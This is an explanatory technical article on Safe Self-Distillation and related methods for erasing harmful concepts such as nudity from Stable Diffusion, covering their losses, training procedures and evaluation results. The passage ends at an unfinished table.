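# Safe Self-Distillation (SDD): removing harmful concepts from text-to-image diffusion models

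## What concept erasure is and how a diffusion model follows a prompt

Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD) is a method that stops a trained text-to-image model from producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. Six researchers at KAIST, a university in Daejeon, South Korea, developed it and presented it in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) at a workshop on deployable generative AI, held in July 2023 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Honolulu. SDD trains Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public code and weights, a little further, until it responds to a phrase like "nudity" roughly as it would to an empty prompt. The model generates all the training images itself.

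Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. The target concept is the word or phrase that names that content. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the name, their method cannot remove problematic content completely.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Training adds random (Gaussian) noise to a real image over many small steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives a partly noised image x_t and the step number t, and predicts the added noise ε. This prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), is called the noise estimate, where θ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises its squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². To generate a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise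 the network predicts, usually over a few dozen steps. Most erasure methods work by altering the noise estimate.

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise on a compressed form of the image, called a latent and written z, rather than on pixels. It follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks made up of an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it. After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the latent into a picture. In SDD's code, a latent holds 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, about a forty-eighth of what a 512 × 512 colour image needs.

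The denoising network takes in the prompt through its cross-attention layers. A separate text encoder first turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). In each cross-attention layer, two weight matrices, W_k and W_v, convert every text vector into a "key" and a "value", while the half-finished image supplies "queries". The layer multiplies queries by keys to get a map of how strongly each token bears on each region of the image, then adds up the values using the map as weights, so the word "car" mainly affects the region where the car will appear.

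The other layers don't receive the text directly, but they also help determine what the image shows. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of layer as the model generated similar cars from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, helped form the car either way. An erasure method that changes only cross-attention therefore changes how the model processes prompts, but may leave much of its visual knowledge intact.

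Left to itself, a text-conditioned diffusion model follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly blank out the conditioning information (for Stable Diffusion, the prompt), so that one network learns to make two predictions: a conditional estimate, with the prompt, and an unconditional one, with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) combines them at every step of generation:

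ε̃ = ε(z_t) + s_g · [ε(z_t, c_p) − ε(z_t)]

Here z_t is the latent at step t, c_p is the encoded prompt, ε(z_t, c_p) is the conditional estimate and ε(z_t) is the unconditional one. The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution, which is multiplied by the guidance scale s_g. The sampler uses the formula's result, ε̃. At s_g = 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the formula returns the conditional estimate, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. Stronger guidance generally gives better individual images but less variety among them. Kim and colleagues generated their test images at 7.5, a common default. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where s_g = 1 + w.

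SDD aims to make the conditional and unconditional estimates agree for a phrase that names a harmful concept. When they agree, the bracket is zero, and no guidance scale can amplify it.

### Why not fix the data, or filter the output?

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions scraped from the web. The makers of LAION-5B labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, and the makers of Stable Diffusion chose not to exclude them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined one consequence in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched the training data for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them. When they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries, an average of 35% of the images contained nudity, and for Japan the share was over 75%.

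The same researchers assembled I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users that tend to produce inappropriate images. An automatic text scorer rates only about 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, yet the team's rather strict classifiers flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from them. A list of banned words would miss most of the prompts that lead to such images. Copyright is a separate worry, because a model given a living artist's name can reproduce that artist's style, and several artists have sued over it.

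An obvious way to keep a model from producing harmful images is to remove them from its training data. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tried this for version 2.0, filtering out explicit images and retraining the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through both versions, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. That is a real reduction, but a poor one for so much computation. Users also complained that image quality had dropped. Nobody has shown that the filtering caused this, since few have the resources to retrain such a model and check, but filters do remove harmless images along with harmful ones.

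A safety checker is far cheaper. Stable Diffusion came with one, a classifier that screens each finished image and withholds it if it seems unsafe. But the checker is separate code, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete the call to it. One 2022 tutorial offered a way to do this in five seconds. Schramowski and colleagues found that a public image site, Lexica, was apparently generating pictures that the checker would have withheld. The checker also misses some harmful images when it is on, and Kim and colleagues point to examples from prompts shared on Lexica.

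### Three families of methods

**Steering at generation time** leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the noise estimate during sampling. The simplest version, which users had already found, is the negative prompt. It replaces the empty prompt in CFG with the target concept, so guidance pushes the image away from that concept. This adds no computation, but it tends to change the whole picture. If the operator uses the negative prompt for safety, users can no longer use it for anything else.

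Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, keeps the ordinary CFG estimate and subtracts a correction:

ε̃_safe = ε̃ − μ ⊙ [ε(z_t, c_s) − ε(z_t)]

Here c_s is the encoded target concept, so the bracket is the direction in which the concept would pull the image. The factor μ sets the strength separately for each entry of the latent (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication) and is zero wherever the user's prompt does not lead toward the concept. SLD also leaves the first few steps unchanged so that the composition can form. If a user requests a nude, the medium-strength setting tends to produce something like a bikini, and stronger settings produce clothing progressively closer to a dress.

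*SEGA* (2023) uses a correction of the same form for general image editing, and can add a concept as well as suppress one. It chooses which entries to correct by comparing the concept with the unconditional estimate rather than with the user's prompt. It keeps only the largest differences, because 1–5% of the entries are enough to represent a concept.

SLD and SEGA need no training, but they compute a third noise estimate at every step, which Kim and colleagues say increases the time and memory needed per image by about half. Both methods also leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can bypass them by running the ordinary sampler.

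**Fine-tuning the weights** is the approach SDD takes. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, also does this, training the model to move away from the target concept. Concept ablation trains the model to produce a broader concept instead, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". The fine-tuning is done once, before release, and doesn't slow generation afterwards. About 1,000 iterations of ESD take an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on one thing makes it worse at others.

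After concept erasure, someone who holds the weights has no separate module to disable. In 2023 the ESD paper went further and described the removal as permanent and safe even against users with full access to the parameters. That was optimistic, since someone who has the parameters can also train them again.

The computation that fine-tuning requires is a more serious objection for newer generators. Kumar, Joly and colleagues argue in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) that fine-tuning takes too much computation for the largest current models, one of which has 12 billion parameters, and that most tests of it have used the older U-Net design found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers are still pursuing the approach, however. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses a form of distillation to erase several concepts at once from flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion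 models.

**Rewriting the weights by formula.** Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training loop at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat each key or value matrix in the cross-attention layers as a linear map W, and look for the new W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ_erase ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

Each c_i is the encoded text of a concept to erase, and v_i is the output it should have from now on. For nudity, v_i is the output that the old matrix gives for an empty prompt, so UCE and SDD aim at much the same destination by different roads. The second sum ties the concepts on a "keep" list to their old outputs. Because the whole expression is an ordinary least-squares problem, its minimum has an exact formula:

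W = (Σ_erase v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute, adds nothing to the cost of generation and, like fine-tuning, leaves no separate part to switch off.

The weakness of least squares is that the best W may move every kept concept, just as a line of best fit may miss every point. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, proves that when a kept concept overlaps enough with the erased one, the edit must disturb it too, by an amount that grows with the overlap. The damage also accumulates as more concepts are erased. UCE could erase 100 artists with little loss of general image quality, but at 500 the quality collapsed, even with a keep list.

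*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method in this family. It rotates the weight matrix instead of adding a correction to it, which preserves the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them. The method erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

### What a method has to achieve

Zhang and colleagues formalize two requirements that the rest of the field mostly leaves informal. Erasure requires that, for every prompt that calls for the target concept, the probability of an unwanted image stays below a small tolerance δ. Preservation requires that, for every prompt that should be unaffected, the distribution of the edited model's images differs from the original model's by no more than a second small tolerance.

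Removing a concept and preserving everything else are each easy alone. A model that outputs only grey squares never shows the concept, and an untouched model keeps all its other abilities. The two goals conflict because concepts share parts of the network, as the two versions of ESD show. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, with very little effect on other painters. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, and also removes some of Van Gogh's style from other artists' work. This wider effect is unwanted when erasing a painter's style, but Gandikota and colleagues wanted it for nudity because so many of the prompts that produce nudity never mention it.

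The third requirement is robustness. The concept should stay erased for every prompt that might call it up, but a test can cover only a few thousand prompts at most. A method can pass with the word "nudity" and with all of I2P, and still fail on an untested string of words. An adversarial prompt is one built to cause such a failure, often with the help of a search algorithm. Kumar and colleagues now test robustness to these prompts alongside erasure and image quality, and they also require the removal to survive when a user can inspect and alter the model's weights. Kim and colleagues note that in 2023 people were already sharing prompts for explicit images online, along with the random seeds and guidance scales needed to reproduce them, and that some were selling tutorials.

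## How SDD trains a model to ignore a concept

SDD fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with a loss that has a single term:

L_SDD = ‖ε_θ(z_t, c_s, t) − sg(ε_θ(z_t, t))‖²

Training shrinks the squared distance between two noise estimates for the same latent. One is conditioned on the target concept c_s, such as "nudity", and the other is unconditional.

The letters "sg" stand for stop-gradient, a common operation in self-supervised learning that makes the optimiser treat the second estimate as a constant. Without it, training could reduce the difference between the two estimates by making images generated from an empty prompt look more like nudity.

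The unconditional estimate can still change during training, despite the stop-gradient. Both estimates come from the same weights, and the empty prompt also passes through the cross-attention layers, so an update meant for "nudity" can shift the unconditional estimate too. Nothing in the loss corrects this shift.

### One training iteration

Training uses two copies of the denoising network, a student and a teacher, which both start out identical to the original model. In Kim and colleagues' algorithm, each iteration runs as follows:

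1. The program picks a target concept. If there is only one, it is the same word every time.
2. It draws a latent of pure random noise and a random stopping step t.
3. The teacher denoises the latent as far as step t, with the concept as its prompt and CFG at a guidance scale of 3. The result, z_t, is an unfinished picture of the concept, anything from near-noise to an almost complete image.
4. The student makes two noise estimates for z_t, one with the concept and one with the empty prompt, and the program computes the loss.
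5. The optimiser adjusts the student's cross-attention layers to reduce the loss. The other layers stay as they were.
6. The teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way toward the student's.

After the last iteration, the program returns the teacher rather than the student. It never decodes the latents into pictures, so nobody has to look at harmful images to train the model.

In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. In SDD, the teacher supplies only the latents, and the student learns to match its own unconditional estimate, which is why the method is called "self-distillation".

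SDD trains with the AdamW optimiser, and the standard run lasts 1,500 iterations. The learning rate rises to 1e-5 over the first 500 iterations and then falls along a cosine curve, which Kim and colleagues found less prone to overfitting than a constant rate. For a quicker run, they recommend 1,000 iterations at a constant rate with a faster-moving teacher. Removing several concepts generally takes more iterations. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that keeps the same loss but changes how the program picks t.

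For the original version, the team also tried generating the latents from more elaborate prompts, based on standard templates written for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. These worked less well than the word "nudity" alone. They suspect that detailed prompts produce less varied images, so the student trains on a narrower range of what it has to unlearn.

### Where ESD and concept ablation aim instead

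ESD also trains the model on its own latents, but toward a different target. Gandikota and colleagues start from probabilities. They want the new model to produce an image x with probability proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η, where P(x) is the original model's probability of producing the image and P(c|x) is the probability that the image shows concept c. The more clearly an image shows the concept, the rarer it should become, and η sets how much rarer. Bayes' rule turns this into a target for the noise estimate:

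ε_ESD = ε_orig(z_t, t) − η · [ε_orig(z_t, c_s, t) − ε_orig(z_t, t)]

L_ESD = ‖ε_θ(z_t, c_s, t) − ε_ESD‖²

Both estimates in the target come from a frozen copy of the original model. The bracketed term is the one in CFG with its sign reversed, so the model learns to move away from the concept whenever the prompt names it. The latents come from the model in training, not from a slower copy. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes this loss as the main erasure term in many fine-tuning methods and applies it to newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

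Concept ablation aims at a broader concept, which Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call the anchor concept. To remove Grumpy Cat, a particular cat famous from internet memes, they have ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generate 1,000 images from them. They add noise to these images and train the model to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it does to "cat":

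L_CA = w_t · ‖ε_θ(z_t, c_s, t) − sg(ε_θ(z_t, c_a, t))‖

Here c_a is the encoded anchor prompt and w_t is a weight that depends on the step. A second term, the ordinary diffusion loss on the anchor images, helps preserve the model's ability to generate cats. The process takes about five minutes per concept.

Concept ablation with an empty prompt as the anchor has essentially the same loss as SDD, as Kim and colleagues note. They object that concept ablation requires someone to choose the anchor. "Cat" is an obvious replacement for "Grumpy Cat", but it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity".

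The two methods also use different latents, since concept ablation normally uses images of the anchor and SDD uses images of the target. Kumari and colleagues tried target images in a variant of concept ablation, which did slightly worse on specific characters and marginally better on artistic styles. The variant could also remove famous paintings, whereas the standard version still generated *The Starry Night* from its title after Van Gogh's style was removed. This modestly supports SDD's choice, at least for styles.

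To compare the targets, suppose the original model's estimate for one number in the latent is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.6 with "nudity", so the concept contributes 0.4. Suppose also that an anchor prompt would give 0.5, that training reaches each target exactly, and that the unconditional estimate stays at 0.2. The last column applies CFG at the usual scale of 7.5.

| Model | Estimate for "nudity" | After CFG at 7.5 |
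|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| ESD, η = 1 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| ESD, η = 3 | −1.0 | −8.8 |
| Concept ablation | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| SDD | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For SDD, the last column would be 0.2 at any guidance scale. ESD's result depends heavily on the scale because CFG multiplies the push away from the concept. Kim and colleagues count SDD's independence from the scale as its first advantage. In the 2024 paper, they also speculate that the negative target limits ESD's removal of nudity.

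ESD may behave more like SDD than the formulas suggest. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tracked how the images that several methods produced for an erased concept changed as the edit was strengthened. Images from ESD settled near what the model generates without a prompt, and stronger edits changed them little after that. So ESD seems to produce roughly the result that SDD aims for from the start, although the study did not test SDD.

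The empty prompt may not be a good target. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared it with other targets on 25 ImageNet concepts, in five groups of similar concepts such as dog breeds and large vehicles. They generated 500 images for each concept and used a classifier to count how many showed it. Mapping "English springer" to the empty prompt erased the breed and left most unrelated concepts intact, but it badly damaged the model's ability to generate the other dogs.

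Across the five groups, the empty prompt protected other concepts about as poorly as an unrelated target did. Apart from a synonym, a close relative, such as another spaniel, protected them best. A synonym did even less damage but failed to remove the concept.

Erasing "nudity" did little harm to the 25 concepts, which were dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. The set didn't include people, skin or clothing, the concepts likely to be closest to nudity, so the result is only limited evidence that the erasure spares related concepts.

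*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) argues that an empty prompt carries no particular structure, so mapping a concept to it also removes the image's layout and fine detail. The paper directs this criticism at ESD, but it applies better to SDD, which trains the model to match exactly the empty prompt's estimate. The paper proposes training on pairs of unsafe and safe images instead. This gives up much of SDD's convenience, since SDD needs only one word from the operator.

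### The slow teacher

The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. After each iteration,

θ* ← m · θ* + (1 − m) · θ, with m = 0.999

where θ* stands for the teacher's weights and θ for the student's. Each update multiplies the share of the original weights in the average by 0.999. After 1,500 iterations that share is 0.999^1500, or about 22%, and the other 78% is spread over all the students along the way, with the recent ones counting most. The quick recipe uses m = 0.998 for 1,000 iterations, which leaves about 14%, the same as 2,000 iterations at the standard setting.

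These percentages describe the teacher's weights, not its behaviour, so a teacher whose average is 22% original weights does not produce 22% as much nudity. It is more useful to think of the teacher as the original model plus a damped version of everything the student has learned.

One of the lag's two purposes is to maintain the supply of training material. The student stops producing the target concept within about 500 iterations, so latents it generated itself would soon contain little to remove. After 500 iterations, the original weights still make up about 61% of the teacher, so the teacher keeps producing the concept and the student can keep training against it. Kim and colleagues deliberately ran the training longer for this reason.

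The other purpose is to limit damage. Kim and colleagues generated images from both networks at intervals up to 2,000 iterations. Given the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", the student ended up producing photographs of sunflowers, losing the painted look as well as Van Gogh's style. The teacher still produced paintings, but without his style.

A longer prompt, for a country cottage in the style of the painter Thomas Kinkade, gave similar results. The student lost the style within 300 iterations, and its images then drifted far from the original. The teacher took about 1,000 iterations to lose most of the style, but its images kept the countryside.

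The drift toward photographs makes sense because the target of the loss is the model's estimate for an empty prompt. Matching it removes everything the name "Vincent van Gogh" contributes to the picture, including the brushstrokes, the colour and the medium of painting itself.

If training continues well after the concept is gone, the images can lose all connection with the prompt. Kim and colleagues report geometric patterns and single-colour backgrounds, mainly from the student. The problem is worst with short, vague prompts such as "Japan body". They call this overfitting and recommend checking for it by generating images from intermediate checkpoints.

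The evidence for using the teacher comes from these series of pictures. They show a clear difference, but for only a few prompts, and the 2023 paper reports no scores comparing the student and teacher. It also doesn't compare the teacher with a student whose training stopped earlier, which would show how much of the benefit comes from averaging and how much from staying closer to the original model.

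### Several concepts at once

To remove a list of concepts, Kim and colleagues make two changes. In each iteration, the teacher generates its latent from one concept on the list, and the student's conditional estimate uses a single prompt that joins all the concepts with commas. Their longest list has 20 entries, from "hate, harassment, violence" to "brutality, cruelty", so a typical iteration might take a partly denoised image of a theft and train the student to ignore all 20 when denoising it.

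They argue that this works because cross-attention receives the prompt token by token and can pick out the words that match the latent. Generating the latents from all 20 concepts together worked less well in their preliminary experiments.

They expect ESD to struggle here because its target contains a direction to move away from. Suppose one concept would raise a number in the latent by 0.4 and another would lower it by 0.4. A prompt that joins them might change it hardly at all. ESD's bracket is then close to zero, and the model has nothing to move away from, although each concept still has its full effect alone. (Real prompts don't add up this neatly.)

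Directions of this kind interfere with one another, at least when a method applies them during generation. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran Safe Latent Diffusion on sexual prompts with different lists of concepts to avoid. Without guidance, 67.2% of the images were harmful. Steering away from sexual content alone cut this to 3.2%, but adding "hate" to the list raised it to 5.8%, and combining all seven categories raised it to 48.8%. Steering away from hate alone gave 72.4%, which is higher than with no guidance. ESD builds its target from the same kind of difference, so it could plausibly have the same problem, but this experiment did not involve fine-tuning.

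The same arithmetic is a problem for SDD too. If the joined prompt leaves the number at 0.2, the conditional and unconditional estimates already agree, so the loss is zero and neither concept is removed. Dropping the negative direction from the target does not prevent this. Using a single-concept latent might, if cross-attention responds to the one matching word and disregards the others. Whether it does is an empirical question, and ESD could use single-concept latents too.

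Concept ablation avoids joined prompts. Kumari and colleagues pool the training sets for the separate concepts and train for longer, so each example has one target and one anchor. They removed four characters from one model and four painters' styles from another, about as successfully as when they removed each one alone.

### What the loss leaves unconstrained

Some of SDD's limits can be deduced from the formula without testing the trained model. The analysis below takes this approach and includes experiments on related methods where they exist.

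SDD's loss includes only the chosen words. Training on "nudity" affects "naked" or "undressed" only because the text encoder gives them similar vectors, which pass through the same altered matrices. A prompt that leads to nudity through quite different words may be almost unaffected. With concept ablation, for example, prompts with the painting's title still produced *The Starry Night*. SDD's neutral target doesn't help in such cases. It only removes the chosen word's effect, whereas a model trained with ESD pushes away from nudity when the word appears, which could offset other words in the prompt.

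The student trains only on latents that the teacher produced from the target concept, and many of these already contain the beginnings of a nude. On those latents, the student learns to match its own unconditional estimate, which usually continues the image already forming. SDD therefore trains the model to add nothing further in response to the word "nudity", but not to remove nudity that is already taking shape, whatever caused it.

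Lu and colleagues had the original model take the first few of 50 denoising steps toward an erased concept, then had a model trained to erase that concept finish the image. With ESD-x, which trains the same layers as SDD, a classifier recognised the concept in 3.6% of images generated normally, 37.8% when the original model had taken the first five steps, and 54.8% when it had taken the first ten. There is nothing in SDD's loss to suggest that it would do better than ESD-x on this test.

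The most serious gap in SDD's loss is that it has no term to preserve the concepts the operator wants to keep. Concept ablation has an extra term on anchor images, and UCE can take a list of concepts to keep. Under SDD, a model that ignored every prompt would have a loss of exactly zero, because it would treat "nudity" like an empty prompt, as required, even though it would do the same with "a red bicycle". Because SDD's target comes from the student and not from a frozen copy, the loss would also be zero for a model that drew the same grey pattern with or without a prompt. The patterns from overtrained students are consistent with a drift in that direction, although Kim and colleagues did not trace their cause.

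Other content therefore survives because training changes the model too little to destroy it. The learning rate is small, most layers are frozen, the run stops after 1,500 iterations, and the teacher averages the student's changes with the original weights. Each of these limits how much the model changes, whether the change removes nudity or makes the model worse at drawing bicycles.

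## What the authors' own tests showed, in 2023 and 2024

Kim and colleagues tested SDD in the 2023 workshop paper and again in the paper on human feedback, which they presented at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. In both papers, they examined how much of the target concept remained and how much else had changed. They relied mostly on five automatic measures, all of which have known limitations.

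### The measures and what they miss

NudeNet is an open-source program with a classifier and a detector. The classifier gives the whole image a single score for how unsafe it looks. The detector marks individual body parts and labels them as exposed or covered. The 2023 test used the classifier and counted an image as nude if it scored above 0.7. Kim and colleagues set the cut-off that high because the classifier raises many false alarms.

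More recent studies show how large NudeNet's error can be. In *VisualErase* (2026), it flagged 36 of 118 images in which a stricter test found no recognisable explicit anatomy. It could flag male torsos, armour and puppets. In *TEA* (2026), it flagged 67.90% of images from an unedited FLUX model, while LlavaGuard, a classifier built on a vision-language model, rated only 11.50% of the same images as sexually unsafe. Researchers also use different cut-offs for NudeNet, so rates are comparable only within a single table. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024), for example, uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion and 0.6 for FLUX, to match earlier work on each. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* relies mainly on a multimodal language model to judge nudity and reports NudeNet's results for comparison.

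False alarms make an erased model look worse than it is, but NudeNet can also make one look better than it is, because an empty landscape passes even if the prompt asked for a person. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a low detection rate does not establish that the image still fits the request.

The Q16 classifier covers a broader range of harmful content, including violence. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable vectors, and classifies an image by whether its vector is closer to a learned vector for "inappropriate" or one for "appropriate". Its output doesn't identify what is wrong with the image, and Kim and colleagues report that it also has a very high false-positive rate.

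The other three measures cover the abilities the model should keep. Kim and colleagues computed them on images generated from 30,000 captions in 2023 and 10,000 in 2024, all taken from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images, as a group, with real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two groups:

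FID = ‖μ_gen − μ_real‖² + Tr(Σ_gen + Σ_real − 2(Σ_gen Σ_real)^½)

Lower is better. Nothing in the formula checks an image against its caption or against what the original model would have drawn.

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, one from the original model and one from the edited model, both made from the same caption and random seed. Zero means no difference. A high value means the picture changed, but it may not be worse.

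The CLIP score is the similarity between the caption's vector and the image's vector, so higher is better. It is averaged over thousands of captions, so a severe loss on only a few subjects may barely lower it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, concluded that the field's usual measures do not accurately reflect the effects of erasure on a model.

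### Removing nudity in 2023

The main test reused the "[country] body" prompts of Schramowski and colleagues. Kim and colleagues generated 100 images for each of the 50 countries with the highest GDP, 5,000 in all. They later explained that I2P was too mild for this test because NudeNet detected nudity in only 4.5% of its images.

| Method | Flagged as nude | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
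| Original model | 74.18% | 21.35 | – | 0.2771 |
| Negative prompt | 20.44% | 14.28 | 0.1954 | 0.2706 |
| SLD medium | 70.02% | 17.20 | 0.1015 | 0.2689 |
| SLD max | 4.30% | 13.63 | 0.1574 | 0.2709 |
| SEGA | 72.04% | – | – | – |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 43.30% | – | – | – |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32% | 13.81 | 0.1587 | 0.2690 |
| SDD | 1.68% | 15.42 | 0.1797 | 0.2673 |

SDD's 1.68% amounts to 84 images, and Kim and colleagues report that few of the images flagged at this stage of training were unsafe. Nudity largely disappeared even though none of the test prompts contain "nudity", the only word used in SDD's loss. However, the prompts do contain the closely related word "body", and all 50 follow one template.

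The choice of target favored the methods that steer generation. They received "nudity, sexual", which had worked better for them in early trials, while SDD and ESD received only "nudity". However, the team chose 1,500 iterations for SDD partly by checking NudeNet's results for "Japan body", "United States body" and "Germany body", three of the 50 test prompts. This overlap probably didn't create SDD's lead, since ESD's images hardly improved with longer training, but separate prompts would have made a cleaner test.

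The authors also compared images generated from longer prompts that people had shared online. For one prompt that asked outright for a nude bather, SDD's images showed fewer exposed body parts than ESD's.

### Removing twenty concepts at once

In the second test, every method had to suppress all 20 concepts on the I2P list. In addition to running the "body" prompts, the team generated five images for each I2P prompt and classified the results with Q16, again using a cut-off of 0.7.

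| Method | Flagged as nude | Flagged as harmful | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.18% | 24.42% | 21.35 | – | 0.2771 |
| Negative prompt | 63.78% | 9.51% | 18.02 | 0.1925 | 0.2659 |
| SLD medium | 74.16% | 7.42% | 14.79 | 0.4216 | 0.2720 |
| SLD max | 56.78% | 5.19% | 21.73 | 0.4377 | 0.2572 |
| SEGA | 74.10% | 16.84% | – | – | – |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 47.38% | 13.04% | 16.41 | 0.2036 | 0.2631 |
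| SDD | 12.62% | 5.03% | 15.14 | 0.2443 | 0.2560 |

SDD and SLD max effectively tied on harmful content in general, with a gap of 0.16 percentage points, or about 38 of 23,515 images. On nudity, SDD did far better than every other method tested, which fits the team's argument that negative directions can cancel out.

With the longer list of targets, however, SDD's nudity rate was seven and a half times as high as when "nudity" was the only target. The rate for ESD-x roughly tripled, from a much higher starting point. An operator who cares mainly about nudity would do better to target only nudity.

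### Did image quality survive?

According to the 2023 paper's abstract, SDD removes harmful content "without degrading the overall image quality". SDD's FID is much better than the original model's, which seems to support this, but FID cannot be measuring preservation. An untouched model preserves everything by definition, yet every edited model with an FID beat it in the single-concept test, and all but SLD max did with 20 concepts.

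Gandikota and colleagues had noticed a smaller improvement in FID with ESD. They suggested that, because MS-COCO contains no nudity, images from a model that has stopped producing nudity may resemble the dataset more closely. If so, part of the improvement in FID comes from the erasure itself.

SDD did less well on CLIP score, which fell by 3.5% when SDD removed nudity and by 7.6% when it removed 20 concepts, to 0.2560, the lowest value in that table. It is hard to know how much of this a user would notice. Real MS-COCO photographs score 0.2693 with their own captions, less than the original model's images do, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better picture. Kim and colleagues give no score for images paired with the wrong captions, which would have shown how far 0.2560 is from a complete mismatch.

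In the single-concept test, SLD max and ESD-x did better than SDD on all three measures. By LPIPS, SDD changed unrelated images somewhat more than either of them did. LPIPS scores should be interpreted with some caution, because with 20 concepts SLD medium changed the images far more than SDD did by that measure, yet had the best CLIP score of any edited model.

A more direct test is to check whether the model can still draw particular things. Gandikota and colleagues did this for ESD-u after erasing nudity, using a classifier on images of ten kinds of object. Accuracy fell by 7% at η = 1, 14% at η = 3 and 34% at η = 10. Kim and colleagues did not run a similar test on SDD. They are more careful in their discussion of limitations than in the abstract, acknowledging that SDD may slightly affect image quality and that catastrophic forgetting still occurs. They add that the model may retain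 biases because the method uses no outside training data, and recommend combining SDD with data filtering or a safety checker.

### Replacing the word with human judgement

A word like "nudity" leaves a good deal open, such as whether a nude in a classical painting should count. The 2024 paper tries to settle such questions by asking people. Kim and colleagues call the method Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), and it works as follows:

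1. The original model generates a set of images from simple prompts that name the concept.
2. People rate some of the images. For nudity, five people labelled 450 images, and the team counted both exposed bodies and covered bodies in a sexual context as positive. For bleeding and artists' styles, where a yes or no is harder to give, people ranked five images at a time.
3. A small network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings from an image's CLIP vector. A high reward here means more of the unwanted concept. For rankings, training minimises −log σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)) over pairs of images, where r is the reward, x⁺ is the image people ranked higher, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.
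4. The reward model scores the whole set, and the team keeps the 50 images with the highest scores.
5. An existing technique called textual inversion finds a vector that acts in a prompt like a new word for whatever those 50 images have in common.
6. SDD then trains as before, with this learned token in place of "nudity", both when the teacher generates latents and in the loss.

The token can replace the target word in other erasure methods too, so the team tested each method with and without it.

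They also changed how SDD picks the stopping step. The 2023 version gave every step an equal chance. The new one multiplies the total number of steps by a random draw from a Beta(3, 3) distribution, which puts about 79% of the draws in the middle half of the process, where the conditional and unconditional estimates generally differ most. Favoring steps near the finished image damaged the model, while favoring steps near the noisy end removed less of the concept.

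In the table below, each pair of figures gives the result with the ordinary target word first and the result with HFI second. "Unsafe" gives the NudeNet classifier's results for the "body" images, and "exposed parts" gives the detector's results for the same images. The bleeding column gives Q16's results for I2P prompts in the "shocking" category.

| Method | Unsafe | Exposed parts | Bleeding test |
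|---|---|---|---|
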